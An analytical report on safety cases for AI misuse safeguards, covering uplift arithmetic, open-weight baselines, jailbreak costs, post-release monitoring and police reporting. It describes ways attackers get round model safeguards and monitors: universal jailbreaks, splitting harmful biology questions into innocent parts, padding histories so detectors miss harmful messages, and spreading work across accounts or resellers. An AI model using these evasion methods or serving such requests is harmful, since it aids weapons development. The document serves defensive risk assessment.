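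The number of claims also limits confidence in the whole case. If each of the eleven claims independently had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be only 57%. Reaching 95% for the whole case would require about 99.5% for each claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined part of a safety case for cyber misuse and expected such confidence to be very hard to reach, particularly for claims about the future. It suggested that separate lines of evidence for the same conclusion might help. Even if one claim is false, the risk can still be within the limit if cautious choices elsewhere in the case make up for it.

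The gap in safeguards that The Next Web reported on platforms run by Anthropic's contractors undermines the last claim in the table, because the evidence for that claim covers only outsiders who might remove the safeguards. A developer making this claim needs evidence from regular checks that the safeguards are running on every route to the model, since a written promise to keep them running would not have exposed the gap.

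A safety case also has to change as the deployment does. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) says that some critics misunderstand safety cases when they assume a developer can make a convincing argument once and then stop testing. It points out that the armed forces keep reassessing their plans for military equipment until they retire the equipment. It also criticizes earlier work on safety cases for AI alignment for neglecting the period after release. Clymer and colleagues do cover this period, since the developer they describe keeps a red team testing throughout the deployment and uses its findings to update the risk estimate.

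### If attempts are neither constant nor independent

Clymer and colleagues list the calculation's six assumptions and acknowledge that some are false. They argue that a developer can make all six conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. The two assumptions about the number and independence of attempts need the most scrutiny, because an attack or a public jailbreak could make both false at once.

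The calculation assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, spread evenly. AISI expects the number of people trying to evade the safeguards to grow during deployment, although most of them will not be planning an attack. Events outside the industry could also affect the risk. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) concludes that more non-great-power conflicts would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. It expresses more confidence that they would raise the success rate than the number of attempts.

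The AI model may encourage more people to attempt attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates expected harm as the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success, and allows AI to change all three. If the guarded model in the worked example led to 15 attempts a year instead of ten, the uplift would rise from 0.00414 to 0.00759. With safeguards that add four days to each request, the original formula gave an uplift of zero, but here it would be 0.00138 because the model prompts five more attempts a year, even though it makes none of them more likely to succeed.

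Uneven timing changes how dangerous a lapse is, though it leaves the expected yearly total unchanged if the success curves stay the same. If all ten attempts began in January after an inflammatory event, a jailbreak in April would help ten people at once instead of the usual 3.8, and add risk about 2.6 times as fast.

The expected number of successes is the sum of the individual chances, whether or not the attempts influence one another, provided those chances are right. But dependence between attempts can change the chance of several successes in the same year. With ten independent attempts in the worked example, the chance of two or more successes in one year is about one in 47,000. If successes always came three at a time, because people shared a plan that worked, the expected total could be the same, but the chance of three in a year would be about one in 435. Three epidemics at once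 might well do more than three times the damage of one, which the calculation leaves out because it keeps D fixed.

In practice, attempts would probably also affect one another's chances of success. A successful attack would teach others what works and might inspire new attempts. A published jailbreak might also inspire attempts, and it would reduce the effort needed to evade safeguards for everyone on the same day. A conservative developer can raise a and D to allow for this, but has little evidence about how much.

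The attempts also share errors in the estimates. The calculation uses the same red-team result for every attacker, so if the red team missed an easy jailbreak, the estimate is too low for all ten attempts. Averaging over more attempts does not reduce this error.

### What attackers ask and what they pay

The calculation also assumes that the AI model affects risk only through time. But a person can spend money instead of time if someone else has already done the work. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of a universal jailbreak. It reports none below $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but some under $300 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cheapest, in Grok's weakest area, cost $24. A novice with close to $30,000 could afford any of these, and might pay even $14,000 to save months.

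The calculation uses the same distribution of effort (the time attackers are willing to spend) with and without the AI model, but attackers who see progress may persist for longer. If guarded attempts in the worked example lasted 180 days on average instead of 138, the uplift would be 0.00624, about 50% higher.

The calculation also assumes that attackers make the same requests to a guarded model as to an unguarded one, in the same order. A sensible attacker would choose which requests to make. If half the requests take one day of evasion each and the other half take seven, the average is four days and the formula gives no uplift. But the attacker can make only the one-day requests and work out the other answers without the AI model, at five days each. Every two steps then take seven days instead of ten, and the uplift is 0.00118.

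Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* that tests with openly harmful requests can miss attackers who change what they ask to avoid detection, and that these attackers can still get help with difficult and dangerous tasks. A red team free to use any wording should find some of these attacks, but only if the developer scores the help the team obtained, regardless of how harmless its questions looked.

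The assumption that attackers gain nothing from extra requests on the same day matters most during a short lapse. In the worked example, a one-day lapse saves an attacker one day of evasion, but an attacker with 30 questions ready would save 30 days. Clymer and colleagues handle this by setting the number of useful daily requests to the most an attacker could benefit from at any stage. This is cautious only if the experts set that number high enough.

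### How far to trust the numbers

Many people who work on these risks refuse to put a number on them. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that nobody could yet quantify the risk of AI-assisted weapons from solid real-world statistics, and set a qualitative aim of putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. Goemans and colleagues also chose a qualitative limit for their safety case on cyberattacks, because a number would have seemed more rigorous than the evidence justified. Anterola and colleagues calculated an illustrative limit for cyber risk, but found too little evidence to support one for biological risk.

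Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy with highly uncertain inputs, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. Their argument is strongest for comparisons. A developer can see that requiring four days of evasion per request is much better than requiring one, or that a response time of a month is too long for a particular success curve, without trusting the estimate of expected deaths. That estimate is less reliable because errors in the inputs multiply. If attempts, success chance and damage are each underestimated by a factor of three, the result is too low by a factor of 27.

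Making every input conservative can also inflate the risk estimate. If experts double five inputs to be safe, and those inputs are multiplied together, the result is 32 times too high. A developer could then find that no useful model passes, or learn to ignore the alarm. Clymer and colleagues share this worry and leave the problem of making reliable estimates without extreme caution to future research.

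A range of risk estimates is more useful than a single number. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes a method that sorts likelihood and severity into broad bands, for events with too little history to support precise probabilities. A developer could run the calculation across the full range of experts' estimates and check whether the decision changes. If the model passes under every plausible set of inputs, the exact figure makes little difference. If the decision depends on one uncertain input, the developer knows to study that input before release.

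### Attacks too fast for the method

The calculation leaves out anyone who can succeed in less than two weeks. Its first assumption is that no novice can cause large-scale harm that quickly by the route under study, so it does not count a would-be bomber who needs three answers from the model. A low estimate of uplift for a biological project gives no information about the bomber's chance of success.

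Including him would not fix the method. At one request a day and one day of evasion per request, he would have his three answers on day six instead of day three, a delay that would deter almost no one. A month's response time would not help against him either, which is why Clymer and colleagues concede that their safety case does not suit such attacks well.

The same difficulty applies to a skilled biologist who has solved every problem but one, since he might need the AI model for only an afternoon. In both cases, the developer would need to estimate how often the safeguards stop a dangerous request the first time someone makes it, and decide before release who should be able to make such requests.

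## Comparing the model with what attackers can already use

Clymer and colleagues compare a guarded model with no AI model at all. But an attacker who loses access to one model can switch to another, so a developer deciding whether to release or withdraw a model has to include the other models in the baseline. That baseline rises when somebody releases a better open-weight model or a rival weakens its safeguards.

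In the worked example, each day of work adds 0.000005 to an attacker's chance of success with the guarded model and 0.000002 without it. If a new open-weight model doubles the second rate to 0.000004, yearly risk without the guarded model also doubles, from 0.00276 to 0.00552 expected successes. Yearly risk with the guarded model stays at 0.0069, because it is still the attackers' best tool. The guarded model's uplift, which is the difference between the two yearly risks, therefore falls from 0.00414 to 0.00138.

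| Daily gain with the best alternative | Yearly risk without the guarded model | Yearly risk with it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000002 | 0.00276 | 0.0069 | 0.00414 |
| 0.000004 | 0.00552 | 0.0069 | 0.00138 |
| 0.000005 | 0.0069 | 0.0069 | 0 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0138 | 0.0138 | 0 |

In the last row, attackers can get an equally capable model without safeguards. They stop using the guarded model, so the uplift from that model is zero, but total risk has doubled.

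A rising baseline also gives a developer with a fixed limit on uplift more time to respond to a jailbreak, because attackers have a better alternative. With a limit of 0.005, the developer in the example had about 17 days to respond. Once the baseline has doubled, the developer has about 72 days. But a universal jailbreak that lasted all year would still provide three quarters of its former uplift, 0.00828 instead of 0.01104.

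These figures assume that every attacker who lost the guarded model would switch to the open-weight one. If half of them carried on without AI because they didn't know about the open-weight model or couldn't run it, the guarded model's uplift would double to 0.00276. Attackers can also use both models and take each answer from whichever gives it faster. A test that only ranks the models against each other wouldn't measure what attackers can do with both.

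### How far open-weight models lag

The best open-weight models trail the best closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, by roughly four to seven months. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported an average lag of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many capability tests. The gap in scores was about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, also includes an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber capabilities alone.

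In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On short tests of particular skills, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier, but on long simulated attacks it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI warned that these results can't be used to infer the lag in other capabilities.

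The US government's testing body, CAISI (2026), judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before. Early reactions had been more favorable, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported excitement that the new model could match Claude Opus 4.8 at agentic work, in which a model carries out many steps on its own. A developer that relied on this early praise to update its baseline for what attackers can already use could easily have set the baseline too high, and so underestimated its own model's uplift.

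There is much less evidence for biology. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives a lag of around four months for capabilities in general. The closest estimate for biology comes from SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SecureBio also reports that biological capabilities are still rising in its tests of models from nine companies. The baseline in biology is therefore probably rising too, but "a few months" is too vague to use in a risk calculation. For a release decision, a direct comparison like the trial of Beam against Kimi K3 is more useful than a general lag.

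Suppose a developer releases the guarded model in the worked example on 1 January, and an equally capable open-weight model without effective safeguards appears on 1 May. The guarded model adds risk only for the first four months, so its uplift for the year is a third of the original figure. With a seven-month lag, it would be 58% of that figure. But total risk for the year, with the four-month lag, is 0.0115 instead of 0.0069.

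The switch may take longer for attackers who want to run a model at home. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier models within a year. Until then, a novice would probably have to rent computing power or use a hosted service, where the operator might notice him.

AISI treats the lag as time for cyber defenders to prepare before attackers get the same capabilities without safeguards. A few months may be enough to fix software but not to prepare a country for an epidemic, so the lag is less reassuring in biology, where Anthropic considers robust defences much harder to build.

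### Tests of DeepSeek, Kimi and other rivals

A rival model adds to the baseline only if attackers can get dangerous answers from it. In *Security Stress Test*, a report for FAR.AI, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, with requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area.

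Somebody had already shared one of the jailbreaks on social media for the previous DeepSeek model. It worked on V4-Pro without changes and took about 15 minutes. The four people who passed Anthropic's 2025 challenge needed an average of 50 hours, about 200 times as long. The tests differed, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but after any plausible correction the DeepSeek jailbreak would still take too little time to seriously hinder a six-month project. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

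Struppek and colleagues ran their attacks through DeepSeek's own paid service, where DeepSeek could still add a classifier. But as CAISI noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2, people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust. A low success rate for prompt-based attacks would therefore be only mildly reassuring.

Mindgard, a company that tests AI security, found similar weaknesses in Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot. In September, the BBC article *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons* (Vallance, 2026) reported that Mindgard had got the models to explain how to make biological weapons and carry out assassinations. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, described a universal jailbreak: "Once the jailbreak works it will talk about any topic". Moonshot began an internal review and said it was discussing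 the findings with Mindgard.

Attackers can use some competing models without a jailbreak. SaferAI's testers found that GLM-5.2 refused none of their tasks in offensive cyber or dual-use biology, which has both legitimate and harmful applications. After a joint evaluation by AISI and CAISI, The Decoder reported that Kimi K3's safeguards also did not block offensive cyber work, although the model was far less capable at it than the leading American models.

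SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark covers refusals in biology more systematically. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts, including 398 that a model should refuse when a member of the general public asks, and the rest it should answer. SecureBio tested 52 models from ten developers, and their refusal rates on the 398 prompts ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. No open-weight model refused even half. This can be consistent with DeepSeek refusing all of FAR.AI's direct requests if those requests were more openly harmful. BioTIER does not yet test jailbreaks, so its scores show what an attacker can get with little effort.

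SecureBio also found that refusals changed within three months. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost 30% more after Google added a filter to its service, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused less. A developer that updates its baseline only when a new model comes out would have missed all three changes.

None of these tests measured uplift. To claim that its model adds nothing, a developer has to show that the rival model's biology answers are as useful as its own model's to the kind of attacker it is worried about.

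### Older models that stay on sale

A developer's older models can also give attackers an alternative. In February 2026, Anthropic still sold Claude Sonnet 4 under its weaker ASL-2 safeguards, which rely largely on usage rules and refusal training and lack the real-time biology classifiers. Because Sonnet 4 lacked those classifiers, Anthropic could not defend this choice by claiming that the model was hard to jailbreak.

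Anthropic argued that Claude Sonnet 4 would add little catastrophic risk even if attackers had full access to it. In the company's planning trial, people using Sonnet 4 scored 42%, compared with 25% for people using only the internet and 63% for people using Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times would call for stronger safeguards, and Sonnet 4 reached only 1.70 times. Opus 4 also fell short of that threshold, but Anthropic gave it the stronger safeguards anyway because it could not rule out the need for them. Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte questioned both models and also judged Sonnet 4 clearly weaker.

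No new jailbreak can refute this argument, but it depends entirely on the capability estimate, and the trial's margins of error were wide, at 11 percentage points for Sonnet 4 and 13 for Opus 4. The true gap between the models might be much smaller than 21 points, or much larger. A 17-point improvement over the internet is also not negligible. Anthropic's case rests on the judgement that a novice with plans of this quality would still be far from having a weapon.

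Anthropic compares its systems with those of other developers and assesses all its own models together. If it had instead counted Sonnet 4 as part of the baseline for Opus 4, Opus 4's uplift in the trial would have fallen from 38 points to 21. A developer that did this could make every new release look safer by keeping its older models on sale.

Open-weight models eventually overtake older models. Sonnet 4 was released in May 2025, and in CAISI's tests GLM-5.2 performed as well as a model released seven months after Sonnet 4. If GLM-5.2 is also that capable in biology, withdrawing Sonnet 4 today would protect few people, though adding classifiers to it in 2025 might have protected more.

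### Marginal and total risk

Marginal risk is the risk that one developer's models add to what would exist without them. Total risk includes the risk from every developer's models. People who disagree about whether to withdraw a jailbroken model often agree about what it can do, but disagree about whether the decision should depend on marginal or total risk.

People who judge models by marginal risk argue that withdrawing one achieves little if attackers have an equally good alternative. SecureBio similarly thinks safeguards offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are free. The argument also applies to Claude Fable 5, which the US government had suspended in June 2026, since other models could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 did. Withdrawal could make things worse by moving attackers from a service that keeps logs to private copies of open-weight models that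 nobody can monitor.

The objection to this reasoning is that every developer can use it. Suppose three companies sell equally capable models with equally good safeguards, and no open-weight model is nearly as capable. If one company withdrew its model, attackers would use another, so each company can truthfully claim zero marginal risk. But using the numbers from the worked example, the three models together raise yearly risk from 0.00276 to 0.0069.

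A series of small increases causes the same problem. For example, a rule might allow any release that adds less than 0.001 to the yearly risk from the best alternative. If companies take turns and each new model adds 0.0009, five releases in a row will pass, and together they will raise yearly risk from 0.00276 to 0.00726.

The strength of either argument depends on whether the alternatives are permanent. The developer of a closed rival can repair its safeguards or withdraw it, so three companies acting together could undo the increase in the first example. Once an equal open-weight model is available, even joint withdrawal would not bring the risk back down. Marginal risk is therefore the right guide for a developer deciding alone whether to withdraw a model, but a poor one for a government or group of companies that can act on several models at once.

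FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes a common minimum for safeguards, consisting only of defences that some developers already use. Attackers refused by one model will probably try others, so everyone's safety depends largely on the least protected capable model they can reach. In FAR.AI's tests that was Grok 4.5, where an attack costing $58 to develop extracted harmful information in every area. A common minimum would deal with the three-company problem, because no company could excuse weak safeguards by pointing to a rival's. It would do little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

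A limit on total risk would not, by itself, help a single developer much. A rival's release could suddenly push total risk over the limit, and the developer could not bring it back under by withdrawing its own model.

Anthropic reports both marginal and absolute risk. It defines marginal risk as the risk its systems add to that from other developers' systems, and absolute risk as the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices. In February 2026 it judged both "very low but not negligible" for known chemical and biological weapons. The absolute estimate is a good test of whether a company is relying on its rivals' carelessness, because it assumes those rivals have similar models and practices. However, Anthropic gave no separate argument for this estimate and said only that its conclusion about marginal risk also held for the industry.

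Absolute risk in this sense is also hypothetical, because not all other developers have Anthropic's safeguards. If an equally capable model without safeguards were available in the worked example, the guarded model's marginal risk would be zero. If every model in the industry were similarly guarded, together they would add 0.00414 expected successes a year to the risk without AI. The models that attackers could actually use would add 0.01104, and neither of Anthropic's two measures would include that figure.

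## Watching for misuse and new jailbreaks after release

After release, a developer has to look for both new jailbreaks and people using the model to prepare an attack. Either search can miss what the other finds, because someone in a bug bounty program may report a jailbreak that no attacker has used, and a trained biologist may get dangerous help by asking ordinary questions without any jailbreak.

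### Where to look for new jailbreaks

A red team that keeps attacking the product after launch gives the clearest evidence because it can provide both the wording of a jailbreak and the answers it produced. Bug bounty participants can do the same.

The developer can compare the red team's findings with the bounty hunters' to estimate how many jailbreaks both have missed. Suppose that in one year the red team finds 12 jailbreaks and the bounty hunters find eight, including four that both found. The red team found half of the bounty hunters' jailbreaks. If it also found half of all jailbreaks, there are 24 in total. The two groups know of 16 between them, so eight remain unknown. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. For jailbreaks, the estimate is probably too low, because both groups tend to find the easy ones, so their lists overlap more.

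Searching public forums and social media takes little effort and finds the jailbreaks that would help the most people. The developer still has to try each one on its own test questions, because a post may exaggerate or describe a jailbreak that has stopped working. Searching illicit markets takes more effort, and finding nothing for sale there is only weak evidence that no jailbreaks exist.

Classifier logs can reveal a jailbreak that nobody has reported or advertised. One sign is that an account's requests are repeatedly blocked and then suddenly start getting through, although they are still about the same subject. Another is the same odd wording appearing in accounts with no apparent connection. The developer can also count the conversations that the live filter let through but a slower, stronger review flagged later. Once the developer knows of a jailbreak, it can search stored conversations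 for earlier uses to learn how long people have been using it and which accounts to investigate.

A fall in the number of blocks may also mean that classifiers are not running, as Anthropic's were not on its contractors' platforms. A developer can check for this by sending a harmless test request every hour through every route to the model. The classifiers should always block this request, so if it gets through, the developer should learn of the gap on the first day.

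### Finding the people behind the messages

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for users who may be planning violence. Automated systems, including classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists, flag accounts and conversations. Trained staff then review the flagged messages alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. When OpenAI bans a user, it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

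Threat intelligence teams investigate groups as well as single accounts. They link accounts through shared network addresses, sign-up details and work habits, and track what the people behind them do over weeks. When one company's model refuses an attacker's questions and the attacker takes them to another company's model, each company sees only part of the project and may learn about the rest only if the other shares what it saw.

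### Why single messages are not enough

An attacker can split a project into questions that each look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives examples involving conventional weapons. A group in Yemen working on guided missiles hid what its software was for and divided the work so that no session revealed the whole purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. In another case, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team building a swarm of armed drones, and eight of those accounts showed only ordinary freelance work.

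In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025, revised April 2026), Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues measured how well such splitting works and how easily a developer can detect it. They assembled 50 multiple-choice biology questions that well-guarded models usually refuse and weak, unguarded models usually get wrong. A weak model then broke each question into innocent-looking parts, put them to a strong model and combined the answers. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly when the researchers asked directly. Splitting raised this to 50.6%, while the best ordinary jailbreak they tried reached 18.7%. Lucky guesses inflate multiple-choice scores, and answering a test question correctly is far from building a weapon, but the method clearly got help that the model would otherwise have refused to give.

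The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen harmful message as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. An off-the-shelf classifier scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the split-up questions. Training it on examples of both attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

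Looking at a user's history improved detection. For each simulated user, Brown and colleagues kept up to 30 of the most suspicious messages, however old, and had a model judge them together. The score rose from 0.71 for single messages to 0.86 for users with a larger model as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller classifier. A simpler system that read each user's latest messages failed once the attacker added enough harmless messages to push the harmful ones out of view. Keeping the most suspicious messages made this padding less effective, but the padding still caused many more false alarms with every detector they tried.

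A score of 0.86 means that a random innocent user looks more suspicious than a random attacker 14% of the time. On a service with a million innocent users, an attacker would therefore rank behind 140,000 of them on average. A developer's own detectors are probably better than the open models in this test, but attackers can also use better models to split up their questions.

The test also assumed that the developer could trace every message to one person. That assumption fails when an attacker uses several accounts, a reseller puts many customers through a single account, or someone divides the work between companies.

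### Ten attackers among ten million conversations

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose people have 10 million conversations about biology with a model each month, and ten of these come from attackers. A detector that catches 90% of the attackers' conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will produce nine true flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct. For half the flags to be correct, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate to about one in a million.

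A large company could read all 10,000 flagged conversations. At ten minutes each, that would take about 1,700 hours a month, the work of roughly ten full-time staff. But these readers would see a real attacker in only about one of every 1,100 conversations, and might easily stop expecting one. A second automatic stage can remove most false alarms before a person looks at them. The accuracy figures in this table are invented.

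| Stage | Attackers' conversations left | Other conversations left | Share from attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags a conversation | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Stronger classifier keeps 90% of attackers' conversations and clears 99% of the rest | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |
| Trained reviewer with the account history keeps 90% and clears 95% | 7.3 | 5 | 59% |

Staff now have 108 conversations to read and can spend an hour on each. But the whole system catches 73% of the attackers' conversations instead of 90%, because each stage misses some.

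The middle row is optimistic if the stronger classifier makes the same mistakes as the detector. Many of the false alarms will involve virologists and vaccine developers whose work resembles dangerous work. If the classifier cleared only 80% of the false alarms, 2,000 innocent conversations would reach the reviewers. A second stage therefore helps most when it uses information the detector doesn't use, such as the user's employer, the age of the account or what the user asked last month.

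Nobody knows whether ten is the right number of attackers either. If there were only one such conversation a month, the same three stages would leave 0.7 true cases and five false ones, and the reviewers could work well for months without finding an attacker.

Repeated use gives the developer more chances to catch an attacker. A detector with only a 5% chance of catching each of an attacker's conversations has a 95% chance of catching at least one of 60. An attacker who needs only one conversation has a 5% chance of being caught. These figures assume that missing one conversation doesn't change the odds of catching the next, but a disguise that works once will often work again. False alarms also add up over repeated use. A scientist who has 60 conversations a month, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, has about a 6% chance of at least one flag, so one flag should not be enough for a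 ban.

The developer also has to measure its detection rate, but it knows of too few real attackers to do this from their cases alone. It can have testers run disguised projects from ordinary-looking accounts, without telling the reviewers, and count how many the system detects. If the system detects 18 of 20, the measured rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 68% and 99%.

### The biological cases Anthropic found

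In September 2026, Anthropic published five case studies of people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. The users were all working scientists or services that supplied them. Anthropic did not claim that any of them meant harm, and it withheld the countries, the institutions and the exact research.

In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and escape immunity. They appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. Although the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request, Anthropic still investigated, and its investigation led to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service.

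Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with the authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days. The platform later sent biology requests to more permissive models, and Claude gave editorial help with the virus research.

Another scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu viruses adapt to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this work on its stronger models, so the scientist used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimated that Claude's help was mostly clerical. This supports its argument that Sonnet 4 adds little risk, but it also shows that people with worrying projects may look for the least guarded model a company still sells.

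The remaining cases show that a classifier can do little once the work looks legitimate. One customer of a reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers did not block it, because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. More than a dozen unrelated customers shared the reseller's account, so a history of that account would have mixed their activity together. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely without interference from the classifier, which Anthropic had designed to keep novices away from known weapons. One of them told Claude to describe the agents vaguely in progress reports.

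Everyone in these cases had evaded Anthropic's rules on where it offers Claude, so the company could ban them without deciding what they intended. It would have been harder to decide whether to ban a scientist in a permitted country who asked the same questions.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of hostile states and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for harm. Because the search focused on state institutions, it would miss novices working alone.

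None of the biological cases involved Claude Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. This is encouraging because Fable's broad biology filters are meant to prevent such cases. But Anthropic released Fable 5 only in June and the cases end in August, so the record is short.

Outsiders also have to take most of this on trust. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes a post on X complaining that Anthropic was again making claims nobody could verify. Anthropic has a good reason to protect scientists it does not accuse of anything, but an independent evaluator could check the records in confidence.

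### What ban totals leave out

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* gives a total of 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. It does not break the total down by type of harm, so nobody outside the company can tell how many bans involved biology. The total can also include accounts banned for breaking location rules rather than for misusing the model.

The number of accounts is also a poor guide to the number of people behind them. Anthropic found one operation, which it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, using nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The number of banned accounts can rise because misuse has grown, detection has improved, or one operator keeps replacing those that are banned.

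The same page lists 398,000 appeals and 42,000 bans that Anthropic reversed, so about one appeal in nine succeeded. The reversals come to less than 0.4% of all bans, but the true error rate could be higher because some innocent users may leave without appealing. For biological risk, more useful figures would be the number of people banned over biology, how many dangerous answers they had received before the ban, and how many came back afterwards.

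### Privacy and customers without records

Monitoring across conversations requires the developer to store private conversations and sometimes to have staff read them. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access to user information and binds them to confidentiality. A second automatic stage also protects privacy because staff read fewer innocent conversations. In the example with ten attackers, they read 100 a month instead of 10,000.

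Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, so the developer does not store their prompts or the model's answers. Hospitals and law firms have good reason to want this because they handle confidential information. A live classifier can still block an answer, but nobody can later read the conversation, run a better classifier on it or connect it with the next one. If someone discovers a jailbreak in June, the developer cannot check whether these customers' users were already exploiting it in March.

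The platform for life scientists used a service of this kind to hide its traffic. Its developers also had accounts outside that arrangement, which probably helped Anthropic investigate them. After the bans, the platform's users still reached Claude through partners with zero data retention. Anthropic concluded that safe access to advanced biology requires some stored data, along with evidence of who users are and where they work.

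A developer could instead store only the exchanges that a classifier flags, or store everything and delete the unflagged exchanges after a month. The best detector in the test by Brown and colleagues needed only 30 messages per user, far less than a full history, although these would be the messages a user would least like a stranger to read. The developer could also offer zero retention for most work but not for dangerous biology. This last option seems the most practical, because few customers need both complete secrecy and answers that the public cannot get.

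### The ChatGPT users and the police

The Wall Street Journal reported on 25 July 2026 that OpenAI had banned the hundreds of users who had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, but had not reported them to the authorities. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) treated the main issue as whether the company should have called the police.

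*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) states that OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions concerned poisons, and that it informs the police when it finds a credible real-world danger. A Romanian account of the investigation, *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, describes a user who got detailed instructions for making a poison and then mentioned killing his parents. It adds that the users may have been serious or only testing the chatbot. That uncertainty is a reason not to assume that all of the hundreds of users were attackers. But a ban alone is not enough when a person asks for a poison and mentions a victim, unless reviewers have good reason to think he was joking.

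The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that OpenAI employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release, but that the company still lowered the model's risk rating that autumn. If that is right, OpenAI had warning signs but no rule tying them to the rating.

American law does not generally require AI companies to report such users, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*, so each company sets its own threshold. OpenAI's is an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 exposed the weakness of this threshold. Police said an 18-year-old had killed eight people and injured about 25, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported.

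OpenAI had flagged, reviewed and banned the suspect's account the previous June, but saw no credible and imminent plan and did not tell the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, the company's policy chief, O'Leary (2026), wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would now refer the same account to the police. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred. She also disclosed that the suspect had used a second account, which OpenAI found only after the suspect's name became public.

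Imminence is an even worse test for biological attacks. A novice who is five months away from a usable weapon can be a credible danger without being an imminent one, and those five months are when the police could most easily stop him. A better threshold would be evidence that the person intends harm and is making progress toward a weapon. Referring him to the police also matters more than banning him, since a banned user can continue with an open-weight model.

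A low reporting threshold would also cause harm. If the developer in the base-rate example reported every conversation its first detector flagged, the police would receive about 10,000 reports a month, nearly all about innocent people. If it reported only the conversations that remained after all three stages, they would receive about 12. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) argues for a law that requires companies to report serious threats, but acknowledges that a police visit to an innocent person can escalate and end badly. It recommends that experts screen cases first, and notes that the law might not settle unclear cases like Tumbler Ridge.

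A developer can respond to weaker suspicions without involving the police. OpenAI said in October 2026 that ChatGPT would become more cautious with information that could be misused when a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). If the suspicion is wrong, an innocent user gets a less detailed answer.

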